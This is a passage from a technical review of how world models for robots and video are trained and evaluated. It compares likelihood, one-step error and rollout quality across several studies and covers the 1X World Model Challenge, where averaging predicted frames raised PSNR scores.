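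Li and colleagues trained a world model for planning by exact likelihood in 2026, but the main text of their paper also gives no likelihood scores. It reports how often plans succeed, how well agents learn inside the model, and how far the statistics of its rollouts drift from those of real recordings. The scores were probably left out because some of the models it is compared with have no comparable likelihood.

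These examples are not a survey of the field, but they suggest that researchers now use likelihood mainly to train models and plan their size, as in the work of Pearce and colleagues, and seldom to compare finished video models from different laboratories. There are therefore few recent data on whether the 2019 disagreement would appear in a current generator.

### Few models, tuned samples

The rank correlations in the video papers are based on very few models. If the two measures were unrelated, they would still rank four models in the same order 1 time in 24, and five models would show a correlation of 0.2 or more 39% of the time. The Kinetics results, which cover five models, are therefore compatible with no relationship, and also with a fairly strong one that looked weak by chance. The colour explosions are better evidence than the correlation because they are easy to see and come from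 the model with the best likelihood.

Most of the comparisons also change several things at once. VideoFlow differs from SV2P in its network, its training objective, the number of frames in training and the way its likelihood is computed. Even the two generation orders that Weissenborn and colleagues compare differ in how much of the past the model can use.

Developers also use the two measures to make different choices. Weissenborn and colleagues used bits per dimension to choose the network's shape, after finding that wider layers lowered it from 1.65 to 1.40, and used sample quality to choose the temperature. Each published row therefore combines a model selected partly for its likelihood with a sampler selected for the quality of its samples. Testing whether training for likelihood itself helps or harms rollouts requires changing only the training objective while keeping the network,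 data and sampler the same.

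## Controlled experiments: changing the training objective and measuring rollouts

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 change only how a model is trained, keeping its network and data the same. The most thorough of them concerns a walking robot. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published world model and trained it in two ways.

### One robot simulator, trained twice

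The Robotic World Model of Li, Krause and Hutter simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its state contains no camera images, only 45 numbers: how fast the body moves and turns, which way is down, and the angle, speed and torque of each of the 12 joints. Fifty times a second, the model takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state. Policies learn to walk in runs of 100 steps, or two seconds, that the model generates.

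Li, Krause and Hutter train the model on its own eight-step rollouts, with a loss that compares all eight predictions with the recording. They report that this works better than teacher forcing. To test the claim, Singh first checked that the rebuilt network matched the released code exactly in its outputs, losses and gradients. Singh then trained it both ways on the ten 20-second episodes that came with the code. Each of five rounds left out a different pair of episodes, so every episode was used for testing once.

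At 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, the error of the teacher-forced models was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained ones, and rollout training won on all ten episodes. One step ahead, teacher forcing was slightly better:

| | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced error divided by rollout-trained error | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

(The table normalises errors differently, which is why it ends at 5.0 instead of 5.9.)

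The one-step advantage is shaky, since it appeared on only six of the ten episodes. The long-horizon result is solid. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), an earlier paper on the same rebuild, compares both models with a forecast that always gives the average state. On one held-out pair of episodes, that forecast has an error of 0.94, the rollout-trained model 0.54 and the teacher-forced model 3.8. The teacher-forced model has drifted so far that it does worse than always predicting the average, so the exact long-horizon factor of 5.9 matters little.

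The difference is smaller at two seconds, the rollout length used to train policies. The teacher-forced model's joint angles are off by 7.0 degrees on average, compared with 3.4 for the rollout-trained model. After 1.5 metres of walking, the error in the robot's position is 0.84 metres for the teacher-forced model and 0.51 metres for the rollout-trained model. Assuming that the robot keeps its last measured velocity gives an error of 0.45 metres, lower than either model's.

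### Errors that grow and errors that die out

In theory, errors accumulate if each step multiplies them by a factor above one. Singh measured this factor directly by starting two copies of a model from almost identical internal states, giving them the same commands, and tracking the gap between them. The result depends closely on how many of its own steps the model trained on:

| Steps predicted in training | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
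|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of a small error, per second | +0.61 | +0.44 | −0.43 | −1.13 | −1.38 |

At a rate of +0.61 per second, a small error would grow about 90-fold over 7.4 seconds, while at −0.43 it would shrink to about 4% of its original size. The effect gets stronger with more rollout training, which is good evidence for the usual explanation of why such training helps. A one-step test can't detect this difference in error growth because it corrects the model's input after every prediction.

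But the growth rate doesn't fully explain rollout accuracy. The checkpoint that Li, Krause and Hutter released has a growth rate of +0.70 and still makes accurate rollouts. It probably learned from several hundred times as much data. A negative rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a model that damps its errors can settle on a wrong answer. Of 17 simulators that did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below.

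Pruning also damages rollouts without making them unstable. To prune a network, one sets its smallest weights to zero, which can make it cheaper to run. Singh scores the result by the share of the original model's skill that it keeps, where skill means the improvement over a forecast of no change:

$$K(h)=1-\frac{\text{error added by pruning at step } h}{\text{original model's improvement over no change at step } h}$$

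With 30% of its weights removed, the network kept 90% of its skill one step ahead, 39% at 100 steps and −41% at 368 steps, where a negative value means it did worse than predicting no change. The growth rate changed by 0.03 per second, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Brief further training restored all the lost skill.

One-step error can still predict rollout error in some comparisons. Among compressed copies of one model, it had a correlation of +0.89 with 100-step error. But among 57 models that Singh trained in different ways, the correlation was −0.50, so models with lower one-step error tended to have worse rollouts. These results fit the scaling results of Pearce and colleagues, who found that loss tracks video quality when the training recipe stays the same.

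### A variance that shrinks to nothing

The Robotic World Model also predicts a variance for each of the 45 numbers, so one could in principle compute a likelihood from it. The result would be absurd. The training loss draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and takes its squared distance from the recorded value $y$. With predicted mean $\mu$, predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ and standard normal noise $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

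$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

This is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the robot is. Nothing else in the loss penalizes a small $\sigma$, and Singh found that the variance shrank steadily throughout training. In the released checkpoint, the predicted standard deviation is 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step error.

Under a Gaussian likelihood, an error of 1,827 standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by $1827^2/2$, or about 1.7 million nats, for a single number in the state. The narrowness of the forecast offsets only about 7.5 nats. Held-out likelihood would rank this model below almost any other, yet it is the only starting point from which Singh obtained policies that walk. The released code feeds the mean prediction back in as the next input, so the faulty variance has little effect on a rollout. Replacing that variance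 with a sensible constant would raise the log-likelihood by over a million nats per number without changing the predicted motion.

The disagreement between the model's five output heads is another measure of uncertainty, and policy training uses it as a penalty. At 100 steps, this disagreement ranks errors very well (a correlation of +0.90), but it is far too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes fall within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian forecast.

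### Better predictions, worse walking

In the audit, Singh also tested whether more accurate simulators give better policies. This involved training policies inside various learned simulators, then running them on a model of the robot that Singh had built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On a walking score from 0 to 1, a robot that stands still gets 0.069 and the policy of Li, Krause and Hutter gets 0.942. Policies that Singh trained in their released simulator, on a small budget, got about 0.6.

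Singh then fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator on recordings from MuJoCo, for between 5 and 320 training steps. All 18 predicted held-out MuJoCo walking better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 failed, meaning that most of the policies trained in them scored below 0.15. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to cause failure. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed.

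Longer rollouts would have given some warning, since only two of the copies improved at 100 steps and only two at 368. But 100-step error did not clearly rank the simulators by how well their policies walked. The correlation was +0.16 (95% interval −0.34 to +0.65). A simulator that Singh trained from scratch on six million MuJoCo transitions had lower error than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran Li, Krause and Hutter's policy inside it, the robot fell in 39% of the imagined episodes, compared with none in the released simulator.

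Singh doesn't claim to know why. The most likely explanation is that a policy in training explores whatever states the simulator rewards, including states where the simulator is wrong. In an earlier round of tests, the imagined states of failing policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the policy that walks. Prediction error along recorded commands doesn't measure the simulator's accuracy in such states. The recordings used to train the simulator also contain no falls.

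The best predictors of walking came from taking a policy already known to walk and running it in each simulator. The walking score had a correlation of +0.79 with how well the policy followed commands there and +0.84 with how closely the five output heads agreed. However, all 19 simulators in that comparison were derived from the released one, and the test may only measure how far each has moved from the simulator in which the policy learned.

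These results come from one author, one robot and one gait, with simulated recordings, a home-made physics model and no test on hardware. The training set for the teacher-forcing comparison was about 0.13% of the size that Li, Krause and Hutter used, and the accurate but unstable checkpoint suggests that more data might change the result. The audit also measures prediction error, not likelihood. The two are closely related one step ahead, because the NLL of a Gaussian forecast with a fixed width is scaled squared error plus a constant. But a list of 45 numbers has no sensor noise or fine texture to dominate the total likelihood, so the results may understate how misleading likelihood can be for video.

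### Training a video model on noisy pasts

The closest equivalent for video is an experiment with world models of *Rocket League*, a game of football played with cars. In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained two one-billion-parameter models on compressed frames, one with teacher forcing and the other with diffusion forcing. Both used the same compression network, batch size and schedule.

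Both are flow-matching models. With $z_1$ for a clean compressed frame and $z_0$ for pure noise, the training input is the mixture

$$z_\tau=\tau z_1+(1-\tau)z_0$$

and the network learns to predict the direction from noise to data. Under teacher forcing, only the frame to be predicted is noisy, and the network sees every earlier frame clean. Under diffusion forcing, each frame in the clip gets its own random $\tau$. In one training clip, frame 5 might be almost clean, frame 6 half noise and frame 7 nearly all noise, and the network has to restore each of them from the imperfect frames before it. It therefore learns not to trust fine detail in the past. During a rollout, a generated frame with small flaws resembles the lightly noised frames it met in training.

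The method is similar to Talvitie's, which put the model's own mistakes into the training input, but it uses random noise instead. Noise is easier to produce than real mistakes. However, it doesn't imitate all of them, such as a second ball appearing at the edge of the pitch.

After four seconds, the length of the training clips, the results were:

| Training | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 32.5 | 944 |
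| Diffusion forcing | 10.7 | 163 |

Over a five-minute rollout, the teacher-forced model's FID rose steeply and stayed roughly ten times as high as the other model's, which hardly changed. FID is computed from individual frames, so the other model's stable FID shows that its frames still looked like *Rocket League* after five minutes, but not that the match made sense.

The gap is too large to put down to chance, but its cause is uncertain. According to Hu and colleagues, the network predicts one frame at a time under teacher forcing and every frame in the clip under diffusion forcing. A four-second clip holds 40 compressed frames, so the diffusion-forced model was also trained on far more predictions from the same number of clips. The test may also have put the teacher-forced model at a disadvantage. By default, Hu and colleagues add a little noise to the past frames when they test a model.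 If they did so for the teacher-forced model, it received a kind of input that was absent from its training.

Noise at test time does not explain the success of diffusion forcing in the main model. The model's rollouts were about equally good with clean pasts and with noisy ones, so the benefit must have come from training. Because the comparison uses only Fréchet distances, it can't show whether teacher forcing had the better likelihood, as one might expect from the robot results.

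### Likelihood against CRPS

Teacher forcing and likelihood are usually used together, so it is hard to tell which one causes poor rollouts. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) separate them in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*. They train the same network from the same starting weights with two different scores, and compute each score either from true pasts or along the model's own rollouts.

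One score is the NLL. The other is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which forecasters of the weather often use. For a forecast $P$ of a single number and an outcome $y$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second is a discount for spread, which keeps the score honest. Take the Teleport doorway, and put its two exits at positions 0 and 1. A forecast that gives each exit one half has an average distance of 0.5 and a discount of 0.25, so it scores 0.25. A forecast that always names the upper exit has the same average distance but no discount, and scores 0.5. So does one that always puts the agent halfway between the exits, inside the wall.

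CRPS also grows more slowly than the NLL as errors get large. If the outcome lies 10 standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian forecast, the NLL is 50 nats higher than for an outcome at the mean. At 20 standard deviations, it is 200 nats higher. Between the same two points, CRPS only about doubles, from 9.4 to 19.4 standard deviations.

This had a practical effect in a simple simulated system, where a point runs around a loop, fast in some places and slowly in others. About 82% of the training samples came from the slow parts, so the network learned the fast parts less well. The network had to use one noise estimate for the whole loop, and the NLL is lowest when that estimate matches the average squared error. A few bad predictions in the fast parts therefore inflated the estimate, and every rollout contained too much noise. Training with CRPS gave an estimate close to the true noise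 level.

The most informative results come from recordings of a real robot, a balancing unicycle called the Mini Wheelbot. The table gives medians:

| Score used in training | Computed from | One-step NLL (lower is better) | Distance from the recording at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | True pasts, single steps | −8.27 | 0.371 |
| NLL | True pasts, sequences | −8.30 | 0.403 |
| CRPS | True pasts, sequences | −10.68 | 0.200 |
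| NLL | Own rollouts | −8.01 | 0.031 |
| CRPS | Own rollouts | −0.66 | 0.021 |

(The NLLs are negative because they come from densities, which can exceed 1.)

The model with the best rollouts has by far the worst one-step NLL. Someone choosing by likelihood would pick the CRPS model trained on true pasts, whose error at step 100 is almost ten times as large.

The model trained with CRPS had a better median NLL than the model trained on single steps with the NLL itself, probably because training minimises the average rather than the median. At the upper quartile, where predictions are worse than usual, the order reverses, with an NLL of −5.49 for the CRPS model and −6.08 for the NLL-trained model. The order might also reverse if the results were reported as averages.

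On this robot, switching from the NLL to CRPS on true pasts halved the error at step 100. Keeping the NLL but computing it along rollouts reduced the error by a factor of 13, from 0.403 to 0.031. Training on true pasts therefore increased the error much more than using the likelihood score did.

On 18 simulated systems, by contrast, Brunzema and colleagues found that training with CRPS on true pasts did very well, while training with NLL on rollouts broke down on every chaotic system because its gradients became infinite. The simulated systems satisfied the model's assumptions that the noise is Gaussian and that the current state contains everything needed to predict the next. The real robot probably violates both. This matches the theory and Talvitie's Mini-Golf results, in which one-step training works when a correct model is available but can fail badly otherwise.

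The rollout versions approximate the probability of a state many steps ahead, because computing it exactly would be intractable. They use a Gaussian centered on a single noise-free rollout, with variance that grows in proportion to the number of steps. This may explain some of the poor one-step NLL, because a variance tuned to suit step 40 may not suit step 1. The approximation would also be poor for a world like Teleport, where the future splits in two.

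### Latent spaces that are easy to predict

Most video world models predict compressed frames, and developers usually train the compression network, or autoencoder, only to reproduce images accurately. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports experiments that change how the autoencoder is trained while keeping the world model's objective the same. All the experiments start from the same autoencoder and use the same robot videos.

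In the fairest comparison, the researchers trained each autoencoder until it reproduced images equally well. They also trained some of the autoencoders to make the next compressed frame easy to predict from the current one and the robot's action. They then trained the same world model on each autoencoder's compressed frames. With the more predictable frames, the model's squared pixel error was 3% lower on familiar scenes, 10% lower at the end of long rollouts and 14% lower in unfamiliar settings. However, the autoencoder needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the same image quality when it was also trained for predictability.

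A change to the decoder reduced this cost. The researchers let it look at an earlier frame, so that the code no longer had to carry things that stay the same, such as the table. With equal training budgets, they obtained these results (pixel errors are multiplied by 1,000):

| Autoencoder training | One-step error in the codes | Pixel error, familiar scenes | Pixel error, end of long rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
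| Image accuracy, ordinary decoder | 0.232 | 14.3 | 47.9 |
| Image accuracy, decoder sees an earlier frame | 0.212 | 14.0 | 44.6 |
| As above, and two codes must reveal the action between them | 0.155 | 13.1 | 39.4 |
| As above, but each code must predict the next instead | 0.046 | 14.3 | 39.1 |

More predictable codes are associated with better long rollouts here, but the one-step error is a poor guide to how much better. It is more than three times lower in the last row than in the row above, while the long rollouts are practically the same and the error on familiar scenes is higher. An autoencoder can always make its codes easier to predict by discarding information. If it gave every frame the same code, the world model would have a perfect one-step score, but every frame of its videos would be identical. Comparing the likelihoods of models with different tokenisers has the same problem.

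Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their *Rocket League* study when they compared two autoencoders of the same design, one with a pretrained vision network and one with a vision network trained from scratch. The one trained from scratch reproduced images more accurately by PSNR (32.2 decibels against 29.7), but the world model trained on its codes had a worse FVD (375 against 163), and its picture quality drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes. They think the pretrained network gives similar scenes similar codes, so a slightly wrong prediction still decodes to a sensible picture and does less damage to the next prediction. If they are right, some of the failure that seems to come from one-step training comes from the codes instead.

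### Rewarding the rollout itself

If the aim is a good rollout, one can generate several, score them and train the model to produce more like the best ones. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, did this with a token-based model of robot video that had already learned by maximum likelihood. The model generates a group of $G$ predictions from the same starting point. A decoder turns them into frames, and a reward $R_i$ measures how close each prediction is to the recording. Each prediction's advantage is then

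$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and reinforcement learning makes predictions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. A few hundred updates improved LPIPS by 9.2%, after hundreds of thousands of updates by maximum likelihood. They also reduced a tendency of the original model to repeat itself.

Results on text games show that such gains can be uneven. Using a small language model as the world model, Wu and colleagues raised the share of correctly predicted game states from 33% to 63%. Most of the gain came from turns when nothing happened, where accuracy rose from 39% to 84%. When the player's action did change something, accuracy rose only from 24% to 34%.

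In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Ctrl-World, a diffusion model that generates views from three cameras around a robot arm. Calculating a diffusion model's likelihood takes a lot of compute, so their reinforcement learning method changes the denoising loss instead of adjusting the likelihood directly. The model first generates up to nine short clips in a row, feeding each one back as input. It then generates 16 alternative continuations from this imperfect history. The reward compares each continuation with the real recording using a combination of LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR, and training moves the model towards the better continuations and away from the worse ones.

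On 11-second rollouts from held-out recordings, PSNR rose from 23.0 to 24.4 decibels for the external cameras and from 17.8 to 19.4 for the camera on the robot's wrist. LPIPS improved by 14% and 11%, respectively. The new model did better than the old one on about 98% of the test clips.

These are the same three scores that the reward uses, so the improvement mainly shows that the training worked. The recordings were new to the model, which rules out memorisation, but if a fault hardly affects LPIPS, SSIM or PSNR, the reward won't discourage it and the test won't reveal it. A high PSNR is some evidence of a good video before this training, because models that get the scene right tend to have a high PSNR. After a model has been trained for PSNR, a high value may also come from other changes, such as blurring whatever the model can't predict.

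Rewarding closeness to the recording causes a more specific problem when the future is uncertain, because the reward is like CRPS without its discount for spread. At the Teleport doorway, a model that always picks the upper exit earns the same average reward as one that picks each exit half the time. With PSNR as the reward, a prediction that blends the two exits would score higher on average than either model. The average reward over many samples can never exceed that of the single best guess, so it does not favour keeping a range of futures. Wu and colleagues' method limits the damage by penalising large departures from the original model, but a model trained this way should still be used with caution for planning that must account for the lower exit.

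Better evidence comes from tests that played no part in the reward. Bardhan and colleagues showed people pairs of rollouts next to the real video and asked which looked more realistic and stayed closer to the video. The new model won 174 comparisons and lost 43 (80%). This preference is clear, but the raters could see the real video, so they were partly judging the same thing as the reward. Bardhan and colleagues also fine-tuned a real robot's policy on rollouts from each model. Average progress on a block-picking task was 0.56 with rollouts from Ctrl-World and 0.67 with rollouts from the new model. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because there were only five trials for each of four blocks.

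Most of the improvement seems to have come from training the model on its own imperfect histories, not from the reward. As a control, Bardhan and colleagues trained the model on these histories with the real frames as targets and no reward. In a test with ten clips per rollout, the PSNR of the version trained with the reward was only 0.17 decibels higher than the control's for the external cameras and 0.23 higher for the wrist camera, and LPIPS for the wrist camera was the same. In the longer test, which isn't directly comparable, training with the reward had improved PSNR by about 1.5 decibels over the original model.

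### What caused the better rollouts

These experiments show that the training objective can greatly affect rollouts even when the network and data stay the same. For robot states, they also show that one-step scores can be similar for objectives whose rollouts differ, or better for the objective with worse rollouts. The Wheelbot results are the most direct evidence on likelihood because they include an NLL for every objective.

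On the Wheelbot, computing the same score along rollouts removed most of the error, and in the robot-arm experiment, ordinary training on imperfect histories did nearly as well as training with a reward. In both cases, the main fault was that the model had not been trained to continue from its own mistakes, so these experiments don't show that likelihood is a bad training objective. They also don't show that a worse likelihood improves rollouts, since the collapsed variance in the Robotic World Model ruined its likelihood without improving its predictions.

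The causal claim is weaker for video. Diffusion forcing clearly produced better rollouts than teacher forcing, but it also gave the model more frames to learn from, and none of the video comparisons reports changes in both likelihood and rollout quality. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern as in the robot experiments, with little or no loss in likelihood and a large gain in coherence. Testing this still requires training the same video model with each objective and measuring both likelihood and rollout quality.

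## A public competition: the 1X World Model Challenge

In June 2024, 1X, a company that makes humanoid robots, released over 100 hours of video recorded by its EVE robots and offered cash prizes for world models trained on it. The compression contest scored the cross-entropy of future video tokens, a measure closely related to held-out likelihood. The sampling contest scored a generated frame. Although both contests used recordings of the same robots, they are better evidence of how entrants respond when a score rewards closeness to a recording than of whether the two measures agree.

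### Why 1X started with loss

1X wanted a world model to test robots. Checking a robot on 1,000 tasks after every software change is slow, and the results go out of date as rooms and lighting change. Its launch post describes a T-shirt-folding policy that got worse over 50 days. A learned simulator could show every policy the same scene. 1X therefore called policy evaluation, or predicting how well a robot will do before trying it, "our holy grail" and planned it as the third contest. Entrants would run several policies inside a world model and rank them, according to the original instructions preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *1xgpt*.

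1X started with loss because of its success in other fields. In slides for a 2025 workshop, the company pointed out that language and vision models had scaled up by minimising a simple token-prediction loss, and proposed doing the same for robots. The slides equate lower loss with a better understanding of the data. The scaling results of Pearce and colleagues support this within one family of models, and so do 1X's two baselines. The larger baseline, with 138 million parameters, had a loss of 8.79 and an LPIPS of 0.207, while the smaller, with 35 million, had 8.99 and 0.217. But these are only two models, and 1X computed both scores from true past frames, so neither score measures the quality of a long rollout.

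The instructions also forbid finding the most similar training clip and copying what came next. 1X warned that this would give reasonably good loss and samples on the public validation data, which contain sequences similar to those in the training set. Its private test set penalised such copying. Similarly, the lookup table of Theis and colleagues has a terrible likelihood only if the test clips are really new.

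### Two tasks on the same robots

The 2025 contests used video at 30 frames per second, with 25 numbers describing the robot at each frame. 1X's *world model tokenized data* lists these numbers as 21 joint angles, how far each hand is closed, and the robot's linear and angular velocity.

For compression, a tokeniser made by NVIDIA turned 17 frames of 256 × 256 video into three grids of 32 × 32 tokens, or 3,072 tokens from a vocabulary of about 64,000. Entrants received three grids and the past and future robot states, and had to give probabilities for every token in the next three grids. The leaderboard score used only the 500 most probable tokens at each position. Neither of the two leading teams explains how it treated a true token outside those 500, so the score is not quite an NLL. It also can't be compared with the 2024 baseline's 8.79, because that baseline used a different tokeniser.

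In the sampling challenge, entrants received 17 frames of 512 × 512 video and the robot's states for all 77 frames, and had to generate frame 77, two seconds later. Ho and Monas (2024) had announced in *1X World Model* that the goal was coherent and plausible continuations, and had welcomed adversarial networks and diffusion models. But entries were scored only on the PSNR between the generated and recorded frame 77, so a cup could vanish at frame 40 and return at frame 70 without affecting the score.

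OpenDriveLab, which hosted the contest, lists two rounds, at the CVPR and ICCV conferences in 2025. A team from Duke University won the first and a team called Revontuli won the second. The final leaderboard, as Mereu, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids*, the Revontuli report, give it, was:

| Place | Compression, cross-entropy (lower is better) | Sampling, PSNR in decibels (higher is better) |
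|---|---|---|
| 1st | Revontuli, 6.64 | Revontuli, 23.00 |
| 2nd | Duke, 7.50 | Duke, 21.56 |
| 3rd | a27sridh, 7.99 | Michael, 18.51 |

### Averaging twenty futures

For the sampling track, Mereu and colleagues took Wan 2.2, an openly available video generator with five billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to continue a video according to the robot's states. It is a flow-matching model, so it starts from random noise and generates a different future each time. Instead of submitting one of these futures, they generated 20 and submitted the average. They report the effect for a version trained without the validation data:

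| Measure | One future | Average of 5 | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, validation | 22.63 | 24.52 | 24.88 |
| PSNR, test | 21.05 | 22.11 | 22.42 |
| SSIM | 0.707 | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| LPIPS | 0.137 | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| FID | 40.23 | 71.46 | 90.71 |

The winning entry averaged 20 predicted futures, which blurs whatever the model is unsure of. Averaging more futures improves PSNR and SSIM but worsens LPIPS and FID, for which lower is better, and FID more than doubles. A wall stays sharp because it looks the same in all 20 futures, but the robot's moving arms blur because their position differs slightly from one future to the next.

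In *Effective World Modeling for Humanoid Robots*, Liu, Chu and Chen of Duke also blurred their frames, using a Gaussian blur over the whole frame, and matched the colours to those of the opening frames. Together these steps raised PSNR by about 1.6 decibels. Mereu and colleagues tried this approach first but found that averaging worked better.

Averaging predicted futures added 1.37 decibels to the test score, almost as much as Revontuli's final lead over Duke (1.44). Revontuli also trained its winning entry on the validation recordings, which added another 0.58 decibels. A single future from the model in the table, which did not have this extra training, would have scored below Duke's blurred frames.

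### Why squared error rewards blur

When a pixel could be either of two colours, predicting a grey that never occurs gives a lower expected squared error than guessing one of the colours. The same is true of whole frames. Suppose that by frame 77 a white cup on a black table is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The average of the two futures shows a half-bright cup on each side, and its expected squared error is half that of a frame that picks one side. Halving the error raises PSNR by about 3 decibels, so the averaged frame scores higher than a frame that could be real. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) used the same argument in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* to explain why networks trained on squared error predict blurry video, and why the blur gets worse further into the future.

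The argument also predicts how much averaging should help. Let $m$ be the mean of the model's possible futures, $s^2$ their variance summed over pixels, and $x$ the recorded frame. The average $\bar x_K$ of $K$ independent samples has an expected error of

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar x_K-x\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|m-x\|^2+\frac{s^2}{K}$$

For a perfect model the first term on the right is also $s^2$, because the recording is another draw from the same distribution. One sample therefore has an error of $2s^2$ and an average of 20 samples has an error of $1.05s^2$, so averaging gains 2.8 decibels. Mereu and colleagues gained 2.25 decibels on the validation data and 1.37 on the test data. These gains imply that the spread between samples made up roughly 43% of a single sample's error on validation and 28% on test, compared with 50% for a perfect model. Most of the test error was therefore in the model's average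 forecast, and generating more samples could not have removed it.

### The perception–distortion trade-off

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that the problem also occurs with error measures other than squared error. They studied image restoration, where an algorithm receives a damaged image $Y$ and returns an estimate $\hat X$ of the original $X$. For a world model, $Y$ is the opening frames and actions, and $X$ is the future frame.

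Distortion is the average distance between the estimate and the original, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$. Perceptual quality has nothing to do with the particular original. It is the distance $d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$ between the distribution of real images and the distribution of the algorithm's outputs, so lower is better. If $d$ is the total variation distance, it gives the success rate of an ideal rater who has to say whether an image is real:

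$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

The best perceptual quality available at a given distortion $D$ is

$$P(D)=\min\big\{\,d(p_X,p_{\hat X}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D\,\big\}$$

where the minimum is over all algorithms that produce $\hat X$ from $Y$.

Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows and that, for the usual choices of $d$, the curve is convex. An algorithm on the sloping part of the curve can get closer to the originals only by producing images that are easier to recognise as fake. This holds for every distortion measure, including SSIM and distances between network features such as LPIPS, although Blau and Michaeli found that the trade-off tends to be milder for measures that capture what is in the image. In the Revontuli results, averaging made LPIPS worse, so LPIPS would have been harder to game by averaging.

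Because the curve is convex, the last improvements in distortion reduce realism the most. The Revontuli figures follow this pattern, although they may not lie on the curve. Going from one future to five raised FID by about 17 points per decibel gained, and going from five to 20 raised it by about 53.

Perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, a loss of at most 3 decibels of PSNR. A sample drawn from the true distribution of $X$ given $Y$ has exactly twice the minimum. If one entrant had submitted perfect samples and another had submitted averages of perfect samples, the first would have lost by about 3 decibels, twice Revontuli's winning margin. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how information theorists have since added a third quantity to the trade-off, the number of bits that a compressed image may use.

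The trade-off constrains only models that are already close to the curve. Mereu and colleagues improved both measures in one version of their model by increasing the number of denoising steps from 20 to 100, which raised PSNR from 24.59 to 25.07 and lowered FID from 74 to 66. In *Humanoid World Models*, Ali, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), who also trained on 1X's recordings, found both joint improvement and a trade-off. Their token-based models beat their flow-matching models on PSNR (about 29 decibels against 20) and on FID (10 to 15 against 111). But among the four token-based models, the one with the best PSNR, 29.37, had the worst FID, 15.31, while the one with the best FID, 10.13, had a PSNR of 29.02.

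Perceptual quality in this sense also does not measure coherence. A model that ignored the opening frames and returned an unrelated real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality. Testing coherence would require judging the opening and the continuation together.

The sampling track scored only the distance between the recorded frame and the one image submitted, so it measured neither held-out likelihood nor rollout quality. The probability that a model gave to the recorded frame didn't affect the score, and a frame with two half-cups could score better than one showing a possible future.

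### Compression with a generated past

In the 2024 compression contest, models received every true frame before the one they had to predict. The 2025 test files contained only the three opening grids, as an entrant explains in the blog post *1X world model challenge*. A model that works one grid at a time can therefore predict the first future grid from true ones, but must predict the second and third partly from its own output. The 2025 score is thus partly a measure of held-out likelihood and partly a test of rollouts.

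Mereu and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch for this track, using teacher forcing. They tracked its validation loss with true past grids and with generated ones. The loss with true grids was too optimistic as an estimate of contest performance. They describe that loss as a lower bound, the value the model would achieve with perfect inference.

Some of this gap would exist even for a perfect model. Suppose one token shows where a cup is. In the first future grid the cup goes left with probability 60% and right with probability 40%, and in the second it stays where it is. A nearly perfect model gives 99% to the cup staying where the previous grid put it. Its loss on the second grid depends on what that previous grid was:

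| Source of the first future grid | Average loss on the second |
|---|---|
| The recording | 0.01 bits |
| The model's most probable guess | 2.67 bits |
| A random sample from the model | 3.20 bits |
| Many samples, with the resulting forecasts averaged | 0.97 bits |

The model's loss is high whenever it has committed to the wrong side. Always guessing left is wrong 40% of the time, while a random sample disagrees with the recording 48% of the time. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position, therefore suits the contest. Mereu and colleagues decoded greedily because they found that random sampling gave more variety but usually a higher loss. Greedy decoding would be a poor way to generate futures, because the cup would go left every time.

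Averaging the forecasts, as in the last row of the table, is the counterpart of averaging 20 frames, but it does no harm here. It gives a probability of about 60% to the left and 40% to the right, which reflects the uncertainty, whereas averaging the pixels gives an image with two faint cups. Mereu and colleagues do not report averaging forecasts.

They tried scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true history with the model's own predictions during training, but it brought no meaningful improvement. This is surprising because other researchers got large gains from training on imperfect histories. One possible reason is that the contest covered only 17 future frames, a little over half a second, which leaves errors little time to build up. If most of the gap came from not knowing which way the cup would go, no training method could have closed it.

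### Different models in each track

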